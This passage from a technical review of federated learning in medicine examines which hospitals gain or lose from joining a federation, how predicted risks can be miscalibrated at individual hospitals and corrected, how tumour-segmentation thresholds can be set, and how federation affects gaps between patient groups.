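| 100 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 0.5 |

The break-even point is about 100 patients. It would be about 420 if the difference d were half as large, and about 25 if it were twice as large. Complex models have more chance error for the same number of patients, which raises their break-even point.

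The argument for personalisation is that the ideal mixture is never worse than training alone. But a hospital has to know d to find that mixture, and a hospital with 50 patients can hardly measure d.

### Separating size from difference

In *Federated Learning in Multi-Center Critical Care Research*, Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues (2022) grouped eICU hospitals by number of patients and studied how to run FedAvg in each group. When the hospitals were small, including more of them in each round helped, as did using smaller batches so that the local models overfitted less. These choices mattered little among hospitals with 500 to 5,000 patients. They tested the shared model on patients from the whole database and trained no local models for comparison, so their results cannot show which hospitals gained from joining.

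Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, tested the effects of site size and differences between sites separately. They used records of 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five Latin American and Caribbean countries to predict death, tuberculosis and certain cancers. Haiti, the largest site with 13,456 patients, gained almost nothing from federation. Mexico, with 1,424 patients, and two sites in Honduras, with 382 and 283, gained much more.

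To isolate the effect of size, Jackson and colleagues randomly reassigned all the patients to six artificial sites of the same sizes as the real ones. The small sites still tended to gain most, so size matters even when sites have similar patients. But the gains often differed from those at the real sites of the same size. In another experiment, they divided Brazil's patients into clusters and created sites that were increasingly different from each other. Federated performance fell as the differences grew, and FedAvg did worse than local training when the sites differed most.

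The two Honduran sites provide only weak evidence about which hospitals gain from joining. One gained much more than the other in predicting death within a year, although they are similar in size. But they had only 11 and 13 deaths, and a third of the patients at each went into the test set, so each test set had about four deaths. Repeating the split 250 times changed which deaths were in the test set but didn't add new ones.

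Haiti's result may reflect the fact that it had enough patients to train a good model alone, or that its epidemic, treatment resources and data collection differ from those elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues think both contributed, but data from a single site cannot show how much each did. The two smallest Fed-ISIC centres are clearer evidence that size alone does not determine whether a hospital gains, since FedAvg raised balanced accuracy by 20 points at one and lowered it by 41 at the other.

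### Three ECG collections

Dege and Hoog Antink show how an overall score can hide gains and losses at individual clients. They treated three public ECG collections as clients and trained a neural network to recognise five findings: normal (sinus) rhythm, atrial fibrillation, a blocked right conduction branch, a leftward electrical axis and abnormal T waves.

The collections differ greatly in size and diagnoses. PTB-XL has 68% of the ECGs, and about 88% of its recordings show sinus rhythm. CPSC, the smallest, has right bundle branch block in about 48% of its recordings and atrial fibrillation in 33%. Abnormal T waves are the most common finding in the Georgia collection, at 42%.

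On test ECGs from all three together, the four federated methods had AUROCs between 0.923 and 0.931, compared with 0.954 for the pooled model. Anyone choosing a method from those scores would conclude that the choice hardly mattered. The results for each collection look quite different:

| Collection | ECGs | Local | Best federated method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | 4,108 | 0.863 | 0.942 (FedProx with label-aware weights) | +0.079 |
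| Georgia | 5,489 | 0.933 | 0.923 (FedProx) | −0.010 |
| PTB-XL | 20,517 | 0.951 | 0.957 (FedAvg) | +0.006 |

Each row uses the method that worked best for that collection, but a federation that trains one shared model has to choose one method for everyone. With FedProx and label-aware weights, CPSC gains 0.079, but PTB-XL falls to 0.939, 0.012 below its local model. Georgia loses under every method, so two of the three clients would do better alone than with that method. With FedAvg, PTB-XL gains 0.006 and CPSC still gains 0.050.

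Georgia's position in the middle may explain its loss. Its local model was already good, so federation had little chance error to remove. Georgia also has only 18% of the ECGs, so under FedAvg the other collections determine most of the shared model. By the formula above, the same difference d would add about 6.5 times as much error at Georgia as at PTB-XL, because PTB-XL supplies most of the average. Dege and Hoog Antink did not test this explanation, and three clients are too few to establish a pattern.

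The large gain at CPSC is also the least certain result. One of the five findings had no positive cases in its test data and another had only a few, so the average AUROC depends mostly on the other three. The gain was statistically significant with only one of three ways of handling recordings of different lengths. With the other two, CPSC's local model was better and its scores varied about twice as much.

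All the significance tests rely on just five rounds of cross-validation. The training sets in those rounds overlap heavily, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of both Georgia's loss and the two gains.

### Twenty-one Brazilian hospitals

Wichmann and colleagues compared more hospitals, but many were very small. They used 22 routine measurements, such as age, heart rate and blood counts, to predict death among 17,022 patients tested for COVID-19. Each hospital set aside data from a fifth of its patients to test the models.

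The hospital with 86 patients gained 0.351 in AUROC from joining with a neural network and 0.368 with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. But its test set had only about 17 patients, and the confidence interval for the random forest's gain runs from 0.09 to 0.63. Most of the significant gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At the two largest hospitals, the local neural network and logistic regression were slightly but significantly better than the federated versions.

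Logistic regression gained only 0.002 on average, against 0.060 for the neural network, probably because a simple model needs few patients. With 22 measurements, logistic regression has 23 numbers to learn, while the network, with its two hidden layers, has nearly 700. Wichmann and colleagues offer another explanation, that averaging the coefficients of a linear model across dissimilar hospitals adds little.

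The average for logistic regression also hides both gains and losses, since only 9 of the 21 hospitals improved. With the random forest, 16 improved. The neural network had the highest average gain but also the largest loss, 0.088 at a state hospital in Luziânia (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.153), which Wichmann and colleagues attribute to an unusual patient population. For most hospitals the interval included zero, so the study is better evidence for the general pattern than for the effect on any one hospital.

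A linear model can still gain a lot where deaths are rare. Vaid, Jaladanki and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction*, studied 4,029 COVID-19 patients at five New York hospitals. They used LASSO, a form of logistic regression that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero. Two of the hospitals had almost the same number of patients but very different results:

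| Hospital | Patients | Deaths within 7 days | Local LASSO | Federated LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai West | 485 | 27 | 0.482 | 0.801 |
| Mount Sinai Queens | 540 | 124 | 0.706 | 0.694 |

The local model at Mount Sinai West was worse than guessing. With 70% of patients used for training, it had only about 19 deaths to learn from, while the model at Queens had about 87. The number of patients can therefore be a poor guide to whether a hospital has enough data. (The hospitals' patients differed in other ways too, so the number of deaths may not explain the whole contrast.)

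Most hospitals gained in a larger and more recent study. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) predicted kidney injury after heart surgery using 43,926 operations at 23 American hospitals, and tested the models on later operations. Each hospital trained its own model once, and another model learned to combine their predictions, a method called stacking. The local model beat the stacked one at one hospital for any kidney injury, five for moderate or severe injury and four for severe injury. These were generally the largest hospitals, and the margins were small.

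Predicting kidney injury after surgery suits federation well. The most important predictor was the first blood creatinine level after surgery, and doctors diagnose kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, so the relationship between the two should be similar at every hospital. Five of the 23 hospitals had too few cases to train a local model for any kidney injury, but the stacked model reached an AUROC above 0.80 at three of them.

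### Iron deficiency and regression to the mean

Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, found that federated training improved results at 24 of 25 blood donation centres. Their neural network used a routine blood count to detect iron deficiency in 54,446 samples from 35,315 people. The average AUROC rose from 0.845 with local training to 0.872 with federated training, the same as with pooled training.

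Zhang and colleagues obtained their accuracy results by simulating the training on records from an existing trial of blood donors, which they divided by donation centre. They had installed their software at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but live training there was still waiting for approvals. Their method, FedMAP, personalises the model for each centre, so the results do not show how many centres would have gained from a single shared model.

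Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.74 between a centre's local AUROC and its gain, and conclude that the weakest centres benefited most. But the gain is the federated score minus the local score, so any chance error in the local score affects both variables. Because of regression to the mean, a centre whose local model scores badly by chance will seem both to start low and to gain a lot.

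The published figures show how large the effect can be. The standard deviation across centres was s_L = 0.029 for the local scores and s_F = 0.020 for the federated ones. If the two sets of scores were completely unrelated, the correlation between the local score and the gain would be

−s_L / √(s_L² + s_F²) = −0.82

A correlation of −0.74 is therefore weak evidence on its own. A common remedy is to correlate the gain with the average of the two scores, which removes the built-in correlation if both scores are equally noisy. This gives

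(s_F² − s_L²) / (s_G · s_S)

where s_G and s_S are the standard deviations of the gain and of the sum of the two scores. The reported effect size of 1.28 is the average gain divided by s_G, so s_G is about 0.021, which makes s_S about 0.045. The corrected correlation is about −0.46, and with 25 centres its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to −0.1.

Weak centres therefore probably did gain more, but the relationship is much weaker than −0.74. Even −0.46 may be too strong, because local models learn from fewer samples and their scores are probably noisier. Regression to the mean does not explain the average gain of 0.027, because good and bad luck should balance out across centres. Wichmann and colleagues avoided regression to the mean by relating the gain to a hospital's number of patients, which does not depend on its score.

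### Choosing partners

A hospital could try to avoid losses by joining only with hospitals whose patients resemble its own. *Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Electronic Health Record Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to find such hospitals without exchanging records. The host, the hospital looking for partners, trains a model on its own data and sends it to the candidates. Each candidate uses the model to turn each of its patients' records into a list of numbers, averages the lists, adds random noise to protect privacy and returns the result. The host then keeps the candidates whose averages are closest to its own.

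Kim and colleagues tested this on intensive-care records with 12 prediction tasks and five clients. Three clients came from the same Boston hospital but covered different periods or record systems, and the other two were regional groups of eICU hospitals. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks and four federated methods.

| Host | Alone | With the most similar client | With all five clients |
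|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, MetaVision system | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
| Boston, CareVue system | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.796 |
| Boston, later records | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.813 |
| eICU, West | 0.770 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| eICU, South | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.777 |

For four of the five hosts, training with one well-chosen partner worked as well as training with all of them. Across groups of two, three and four clients, selection matched or beat the full federation in 13 of 15 cases. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the main benefit of selection is that it uses fewer resources, not that it improves accuracy.

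The test was also easy, because every Boston client could choose another from the same hospital and each eICU group could choose the other. Yet the rank correlation between similarity and the change in the host's performance was only about 0.42, so the method could easily be wrong about an individual partner. It compares only the patients' records, so it would not detect a hospital with similar patients but different labelling.

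The partners' relative sizes may also matter. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026) compared federations with the same total amount of data. Those with one large site and several small ones learned better than those with equal sites, especially when there was little data overall. The suggested reason is that the large site's model gives the small sites a better starting point. However, the study compared whole federations, so it does not show that each small site did better than it would have alone.

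A small federation can provide much of the benefit. When Cao and colleagues built networks of randomly chosen hospitals, the first four hospitals accounted for about half of the improvement from one hospital to 23.

### Using a model without helping to train it

A hospital can also use a finished federated model without helping to train it. It then avoids the work of training and the privacy risk of sending out model updates.

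Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models*, compared three options for a hospital: joining a federation, using its model without joining, and training alone. They simulated a federation from 11 hospital datasets of 133 to about 1,639 men with suspected prostate cancer, and predicted which men had a significant cancer and needed a biopsy. To test use without joining, they trained the model on ten datasets and tested it on the eleventh.

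On average, the three options were almost equal. The AUROC was 0.840 for local training, 0.842 for joining and 0.839 for using the others' model, compared with 0.847 for pooled training. The best choice depended on how many patients a hospital had. Above about 250, local training was best for the hospital's own patients. Below that, using the others' model was about as good as joining. Joining did not become noticeably better than using the others' model until around 250 patients, by which point local training was already better than both.

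The table at the start of this section has the same pattern. A hospital with 50 of the 10,000 patients hardly changes the shared model, so it gets almost the same result whether or not it joins. A hospital large enough to influence the model may not need it.

The threshold of 250 applies to a logistic regression with only eight coefficients, and larger models usually need more data. Burkhart and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their much larger event model. As a health system's own data grew, a locally trained model eventually performed nearly as well as, or better than, a federated model from the other two systems.

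A model trained across several hospitals is usually a safer choice for an outside hospital than a model trained at one. In Kazlouski and colleagues' study, single-hospital models scored 0.041 lower on other hospitals' patients than federated models that were also trained without those patients' data. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* shows that one Florida centre, Jacksonville, lost a little accuracy by joining but would have lost far more by adopting the model from its partner, Gainesville. For predicting a long stay in intensive care, Jacksonville's own model had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the federated model and 0.82 for Gainesville's.

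Cao and colleagues tested their stacked model at four hospitals that had not helped to train it, and its AUROC for any kidney injury was 0.865. They did not train local models there, so those hospitals might have done as well with models trained only on their own data.

A federated model's advantage over local models at outside clinics can grow without the federated model itself improving. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), this advantage rose from 0.041 with three training sites to 0.097 with 50, but the federated model's AUROC peaked at only 0.603 with ten sites and was 0.597 with 50. Part of the increase therefore probably came from weaker local models in the comparison.

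Nobody will build the shared model if every small hospital waits for a finished one and every large hospital trains alone. Kazlouski and colleagues suggest that a group of large hospitals could maintain a federated model alongside their own local ones and share it with smaller hospitals, either free or for a fee.

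## Are the predicted risks right at each hospital?

The predicted risks are often wrong at individual hospitals. A shared model can be well calibrated over all patients and still overstate risk at one hospital and understate it at another. Few federated studies check for this, and none of the nine earlier patient-record studies that Tertulino and colleagues compared with their own reported calibration. A hospital that wants to act on the predicted risks usually has to check and correct them itself, whether or not it helped train the model.

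### Measuring calibration

The usual measures work with log-odds, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The calibration intercept, α, is the amount to add to every patient's log-odds so that the predicted number of outcomes matches the observed number:

logit(corrected risk) = logit(predicted risk) + α

The ideal calibration intercept is 0, and a negative intercept means that the predicted risks are too high. With an intercept of −0.69, for example, the true odds are half the predicted odds.

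The calibration slope, b, comes from a regression that can also stretch or compress the predictions:

logit(corrected risk) = a + b · logit(predicted risk)

The ideal slope is 1. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% should be 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% should be 25%. A slope below 1 therefore means the predictions are too extreme, which is a common sign of overfitting. A slope above 1 means they differ too little between patients.

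The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if it occurred and 0 if not:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better, but the score depends on the outcome rate π as well as on the model. Predicting the average risk for every patient gives a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.09 at a hospital with a 10% outcome rate and about 0.02 at one with a 2% rate. A model that scores 0.05 would therefore be good at the first hospital but worse than predicting the average risk at the second.

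Some studies also report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predicted risk.

### Correcting for a different outcome rate

Suppose a model trained where 10% of patients have the outcome gives a patient a risk of 30%. A hospital where only 2% have it can correct this figure with Bayes' rule, which in odds form is

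odds(outcome | x) = [P(x | outcome) / P(x | no outcome)] · odds(outcome)

The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the patient's findings x point towards the outcome. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A risk of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429.
2. The outcome odds in the training data are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111, so the likelihood ratio is 0.429/0.111 = 3.86.
3. The outcome odds at the hospital are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, so the patient's odds there are 3.86 × 0.0204 = 0.079.
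4. Odds of 0.079 are a risk of 7.3%.

In log-odds, the whole correction is a single shift:

logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local)

Here it subtracts 1.69 from every patient's log-odds. The order of the patients stays the same, so the correction does not change the AUROC.

Client drift can make the true rate the wrong value for π_train in a federated model. In the earlier example, averaging gave a predicted risk of 9% instead of 25.5%, so using 25.5% as π_train would give the wrong shift. The server first has to recalibrate such a model on the federation's own patients.

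### When patients with the outcome look different

Like logit adjustment, the correction assumes pure label skew, meaning that patients with the outcome look alike at both hospitals, and so do patients without it. If the hospitals differ in other ways, the correction can be harmful.

Suppose both hospitals have the same risks, 30% for patients with a certain finding and 1% for everyone else. At the first hospital 31% of patients have the finding, and at the second 3.4% do. The outcome rates are again 10% and 2%, but now the original prediction of 30% is right at both hospitals. Lowering it to 7% would make it less than a quarter of the true risk.

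A hospital can distinguish these two situations by comparing its average predicted risk with its outcome rate, but not from the outcome rate alone. If the assumption holds, the corrected risks should average 2% at the second hospital. In this example they average only 0.4%, whereas the uncorrected risks average 2%. Real hospitals probably lie between these extremes, so each needs outcomes from its own patients to know how much of the correction to apply.

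### The same alert at two hospitals

Doctors often see a model's output as an alert rather than a predicted risk. Suppose an alert goes off for 80% of patients with the outcome (its sensitivity) and does not go off for 90% of those without it (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each hospital.

| | 10% have the outcome | 2% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 80 of 100 patients | 16 of 20 patients |
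| False alarms | 90 of 900 patients | 98 of 980 patients |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |

The model ranks patients just as well at the second hospital, but doctors there see about six false alarms for each correct one and may soon start ignoring the model.

Correcting the risks does not raise the 14%, but the hospital can use the corrected risks to choose a cut-off. If doctors want an alert only when the corrected risk is at least 20%, the second hospital has to set the cut-off at 58% on the uncorrected scale. That produces fewer false alarms but misses more patients, and the hospital has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

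### Why weighting deaths inflates risk

Some miscalibration comes from the training method. When deaths are rare, researchers often give each death extra weight in the training error so that the model does not neglect them. If the true risk for a certain kind of patient is p, each death has weight ω and the model predicts q, the expected error is

−ω·p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when

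q/(1 − q) = ω · p/(1 − p)

Weighting therefore multiplies the predicted odds by ω, which adds ln ω to the log-odds. With ω = 9, a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a predicted risk of 50%.

In the comparison by Tertulino and colleagues, each client weighted deaths by its own ratio of survivors to deaths, up to a limit of 20. Mortality over the 49 eICU hospitals was 9.97%, a ratio of about 9 to 1, so the weighting would produce a calibration intercept of about −ln 9, or −2.2. The intercepts for the seven federated methods were between −2.13 and −2.20. In the Boston federation, the emergency department had over 40 survivors for each death, so the limit applied. Weighting by 20 would produce an intercept of about −ln 20, or −3.0, and the intercepts there ranged from −2.63 to −3.03.

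Oversampling, which adds artificial deaths to the training data, can distort the risks even more. In Boston, the FedAdagrad model trained with oversampling had an AUROC of 0.820, but its average predicted risk for survivors was 72%. At a cut-off of 50%, the model predicted that 84% of test patients would die. Only 2.9% of those patients died, barely more than the overall rate of 2.35%.

### Platt scaling repairs the pooled risks

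Platt scaling fits the slope regression described above to patients the model did not train on, then uses it to correct every later prediction. It estimates only two numbers, a and b. The table shows its effect on Tertulino and colleagues' SCAFFOLD model.

| | Boston, before | Boston, after | eICU, before | eICU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.83 | 0.00 | −2.15 | 0.01 |
| Slope | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
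| Brier score | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.173 | 0.073 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.006 |

Giving every patient the average mortality would score 0.023 in Boston and 0.090 on eICU. The uncorrected model did worse than this baseline, and the corrected model did somewhat better. The other six methods improved in much the same way, and the AUROC did not change. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can fit any non-decreasing curve, calibrated almost as well. But it assigns the same risk to groups of patients whose original predictions differed, which lowered the AUPRC by about 0.015.

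Models trained without weighting deaths had the same Brier scores as the recalibrated weighted models and ranked patients similarly. Hospitals that only want accurate risks therefore have little reason to weight deaths.

All of these calibration results are for pooled patients. Tertulino and colleagues fitted the correction on the pooled validation patients from all clients and tested it on the pooled test patients. They reported only the AUROC for individual hospitals. An expected calibration error of 0.006 over 49 hospitals therefore does not show whether the predicted risks were right at any one of them, since overestimates at some hospitals can cancel underestimates at others.

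The predicted risks may be wrong at individual eICU hospitals because each hospital weighted deaths by its own ratio. Every hospital therefore trained as if half its patients died, which removed the differences in mortality from training. The pooled correction then lowered every patient's log-odds by about 2.2. If the hospitals differed only in mortality, the correct reduction would be 2.9 where mortality was 5.3% and 1.6 where it was 17.5%. A patient with the warning sign from the first section would get a risk of 31% everywhere, when the correct risk would be 18% at the lower mortality rate and 46% at the higher one. The actual model also used the type of intensive care unit and where the patient came from, which may account for some of the difference in mortality, so the real errors are probably smaller.

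Each hospital could fit its own correction instead, but small hospitals have too few deaths to estimate it precisely. A client with 100 deaths had about ten in its validation data, so the 95% confidence interval for its intercept extends at least 0.62 in either direction. The corrected odds could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of 1.9. A pooled correction avoids this random error but ignores how the hospital differs from the rest.

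### Sixteen Dutch heart-valve hospitals

An older study, *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* (Yordanov, Ravelli and colleagues, 2024), checked hospitals individually. Its models predicted death within 30 days of TAVI, a procedure that replaces a heart valve through a catheter. The data covered 16,661 procedures from all 16 Dutch hospitals that perform TAVI. Overall mortality was 3.4%, ranging from 1.2% to 5.8% across hospitals.

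In one study, logistic regressions were trained on 15 of 16 hospitals at a time and tested on the one left out. The models trained with FedAvg were well calibrated on average, with a calibration intercept of 0.01 and a slope of 1.04. But they were miscalibrated at 7 of the 16 hospitals, where the 95% confidence interval for the intercept excluded 0 or the interval for the slope excluded 1. Chance alone would produce one or two such hospitals.

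Federated training does not seem to be the cause, because the pooled model was also miscalibrated at seven hospitals. An ensemble of the hospitals' local models was miscalibrated at six. These are the results after a common recalibration on the training hospitals' patients, much like pooled Platt scaling. Without this step, calibration was significantly worse, so it helped, but it did not make the risks right everywhere. (It also required the hospitals to share each patient's outcome and predicted risk. Yordanov and colleagues describe a federated alternative but did not test it.)

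Seven is a rough guide to how many hospitals had a real problem. An average hospital had about 35 deaths, so its predicted odds had to be off by about 40% before the intercept would clearly differ from 0. Smaller errors, and large ones at small hospitals, could easily have gone unnoticed. At a very large hospital, though, the test can detect an error too small to matter.

Training a model at each hospital on its own data did not solve the problem. In a separate test on patients from the same hospitals, these local models were miscalibrated at 13 of the 14 hospitals where Yordanov and colleagues could fit one. Their average intercept was close to 0, but their average slope was only 0.54, so they greatly exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. FedAvg had a slope of 0.86 in the same kind of test. A local model gets its hospital's average risk right by design, but because each hospital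 had few deaths, it probably overfits when estimating which patients are at higher risk.

### A large and a small site

The Dutch pattern also appears in *FedMann* (Sommers, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a federation of two very unequal sites. It used records of 4,887 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from the American veterans' health system and 261 from Boston Medical Center to predict which patients would not receive the recommended first treatment.

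| Model and test site | Intercept | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, veterans' system | −0.03 | 0.93 | 0.182 |
| Federated, Boston | −0.09 | 0.76 | 0.171 |
| Boston's local model, Boston | 1.82 | 2.30 | 0.171 |

The federated model was better calibrated at the large site than at the small one, as expected, since the large site had about 95% of the weight. It was still much better calibrated in Boston than Boston's own model, whose predictions differed too little between patients. Sommers and colleagues probably estimated the high intercept of 1.82 together with the slope. If so, the two have to be interpreted together, and a predicted risk of 23% would correspond to an actual risk of about 28%, a modest error.

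The two models had the same Brier score in Boston, although their calibration differed. Predicting Boston's average risk for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.177, and neither model did much better. Boston had only about 105 test patients, roughly 25 of whom did not receive the recommended treatment, so the calibration slopes there are very uncertain.

Sommers and colleagues also gave the two sites equal weight. This raised the first-round model's AUROC in Boston slightly, from 0.68 to 0.70, which could be chance. But the calibration slope went from 0.83 to 1.44 and the intercept from 0.02 to 0.80. Giving a small hospital more weight can therefore make its predicted risks less accurate if its local model is unreliable. The study is a weak test of the correction for outcome rates, because the rates were similar, at 28% in the veterans' system and 23% in Boston.

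### Adjusting antibiotic risks to local resistance

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) tested that correction directly at hospitals that had not contributed training data. The study used 7.5 million test results from four American academic medical centres. Its models predict whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection, one to three days before the laboratory can report the result.

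Resistance rates vary between places. At these four centres, for example, 54% of samples of the gut bacterium *Enterococcus faecium* were resistant to vancomycin, compared with about 30% nationally. A predicted 60% risk of resistance at the centres' rate would become 35% at the national rate, using the formula above.

The researchers trained models on three centres, recalibrated them there and applied them to the fourth, with and without the correction for local resistance. This gave 20 combinations of centre and model. The last row of the table shows an artificial test in which they resampled patients until 40% of results showed resistance.

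| Test | Combinations that improved | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 15 of 20 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| Resistance differed by at least 3 points | 4 of 5 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| Resampled to 40% resistance | not reported | 0.20 | 0.06 |

As expected, the correction helped most where resistance differed most. But at the real centres it removed only about 40% of the error even in the favourable cases, and it brought no improvement in a quarter of all combinations. The benefit was larger in the artificial test partly because the resampling left the predictions for resistant and for susceptible samples unchanged, which guaranteed that the correction's main assumption held.

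Hospitals may see smaller benefits in practice. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used the resistance rate of the same patients they were testing, but a hospital would have to use last year's figures. They also trained the model on pooled data instead of using federated learning. The correction does not depend on how the model was trained, but federated training could add other errors, such as the drift described above.

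Testing on the training centres would have hidden most of the problem. For patients from all four of those centres combined, the typical calibration error was only 0.006. Even that figure is too low, because the researchers used the test data to choose between recalibration methods.

### One threshold for tumour outlines

For a tumour outline, a wrong error rate is the equivalent of a wrong risk. A segmentation model gives each point in a brain scan a probability of being tumour, and someone has to choose the cut-off for counting a point as tumour. Shahid, whose comparison of cut-offs at 20 institutions was discussed earlier, chose the cut-off with a method called conformal risk control.

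The method marks every point with a probability of at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ marks more of the brain and misses less tumour. Researchers then take n calibration scans with known outlines and compute R(λ), the average share of the tumour that the model misses. They choose the smallest λ for which

R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10

The second term adds a safety margin in case the model misses the next patient's tumour completely. If that patient comes from the same population as the calibration scans, the expected share of the tumour missed is at most 10%. With pooled scans, that population is the whole federation, so the guarantee does not cover each hospital separately.

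An institution can instead use only its own scans, but the safety margin is then a serious obstacle. With five scans, the margin is 1/6, or 17%, which already exceeds the target. The institution needs at least nine scans, and with exactly nine, the model must not have missed any tumour. When no smaller λ qualifies, the method sets λ to its maximum and marks almost the whole scan.

Shrinkage is a compromise between the two. Each institution sends the server its curve R_k(λ), and the server mixes it with the curve for all patients:

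w_k · R_k(λ) + (1 − w_k) · R_all(λ) + safety margin, where w_k = n_k / (n_k + n_0)

With n_0 = 19, an institution's own curve gets 21% of the weight if it has five calibration scans and 91% if it has 191. The safety margin combines the local and pooled margins in a similar way. Shahid chose this formula by analogy, so unlike the pooled method, it has no mathematical guarantee.

The table gives averages over three random divisions of the scans into calibration and test halves.

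| Threshold | Institutions above 10% missed | Share missed at the worst institution | Marked volume relative to the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all, from pooled scans | 8.0 of 20 | 17.8% | 1.5 times |
| Each institution's own | 1.3 | 11.1% | 83 times |
| Unweighted average of the local thresholds | 1.7 | 11.3% | 2.3 times |
| Shrinkage, n_0 = 9 | 1.3 | 11.2% | 29 times |
| Shrinkage, n_0 = 19 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 2.0 times |

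Local thresholds nearly solve the problem statistically, but an outline 83 times the size of the tumour is useless to a surgeon. Shrinkage with n_0 = 19 and the much simpler unweighted average both keep the outlines usable. The unweighted average has fewer failures than shrinkage but slightly larger outlines. Shahid chose 19 after seeing how different values performed on the test scans, so the shrinkage result may be slightly optimistic.

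### How strong is the evidence of failure?

Some of the eight failures may be due to chance. The pooled threshold brings the average to just under 10%, so even if all the institutions were alike, many would land slightly above the target by chance. Some institutions had only a few test scans, which makes such failures more likely.

The institution with 30% of all patients provides better evidence. The pooled threshold missed 15.0% of the tumour there, which is unlikely to be due to chance with so many test scans. If the overall average was about 10%, the other institutions must have averaged about 8%.

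Shahid also looked for the smallest outlines that kept the patient-level average below 10%, with a separate threshold for each institution. This did even more harm: about 12 of the 20 institutions failed, and at the worst one the outlines missed 35% of the tumour. The method reduced the outlined volume by allowing large errors at small institutions with difficult scans, because those errors hardly affect an average over patients.

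Most of the improvement from shrinkage seems to come from extra caution at small institutions, and little from knowing their patients better. When Shahid removed the safety margin, eight or nine institutions failed again, about as many as with the pooled threshold. The unweighted average benefits in a similar way, because institutions with few scans have very high local thresholds that raise the shared one. A pooled threshold with a stricter target, such as 5%, might do just as well, but Shahid does not report that comparison.

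### Had the model already seen the scans?

Shahid used an already trained model from MONAI, an open-source medical imaging project, and states that it was trained on BraTS 2021, a public collection of brain tumour scans. The test data, FeTS 2022, come from the same collection. *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024) describes FeTS 2022 as 1,251 scans based on BraTS 2021, and *BMAD* (2023) gives the same number for the BraTS 2021 training set. If Shahid is right about the training data, the model was probably trained on nearly all the scans used to test it.

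The statement may be wrong, however. Shahid probably used MONAI's public brain tumour model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that model's description names the 2018 edition of BraTS, with 285 scans. Some overlap is still likely, because the collection has grown over the years. *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition as an update that took the collection from 660 cases to 2,000. If the model was trained on the 2018 edition, at most 285 of the 1,251 scans, or 23%, could have been in its training data.

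If the model was trained on all the test scans, it would miss more tumour in new patients than in this test, and thresholds chosen on those scans would be too low for new patients. If it was trained on only the older scans, institutions that contributed early would look easier than those that joined later. Part of the apparent difference between hospitals, possibly including the 15% at the large institution, would then come from the overlap between training and test scans.

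The model's developers had also trained it on pooled scans, so the study is about how to set thresholds across hospitals for a finished model. Shahid lists models trained by federated learning among the things still to test.

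## Does federated training widen or narrow gaps between patient groups?

Federated training tends to narrow gaps between patient groups when it improves predictions at the hospitals that the worse-served group attends, and to widen them when it makes those predictions worse. In the study that tested this most directly, gaps by race, sex and age within hospitals were smaller with FedAvg than with local training, but some groups had so few deaths that chance could account for much of the difference.

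Good evidence is scarce, although the topic is widely discussed. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review, counted 32 of 38 studies as addressing fairness, but a study could qualify with only a substantive discussion of equity. Half of the 38 dealt with fairness between institutions, which does not guarantee fairness between patients.

### Gaps between and within hospitals

Suppose a model detects 70% of sick patients at a small hospital and 90% at a large one, in every patient group. If 80% of one group's sick patients attend the small hospital and the rest attend the large one, the model detects 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74% of them. If only 10% of another group's sick patients attend the small hospital, the model detects 88% of that group, which is 14 points higher solely because more of them attend the large hospital.

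With two hospitals, this gap is the difference in sensitivity multiplied by the difference in attendance, here 20 points × 0.7 = 14 points. Federation changes the gap by changing the sensitivities. If joining raises the small hospital's sensitivity to 85% and the large hospital's stays the same, the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. If the small hospital is instead one of those that lose from joining, and its sensitivity drops to 60%, the gap grows to 21 points.

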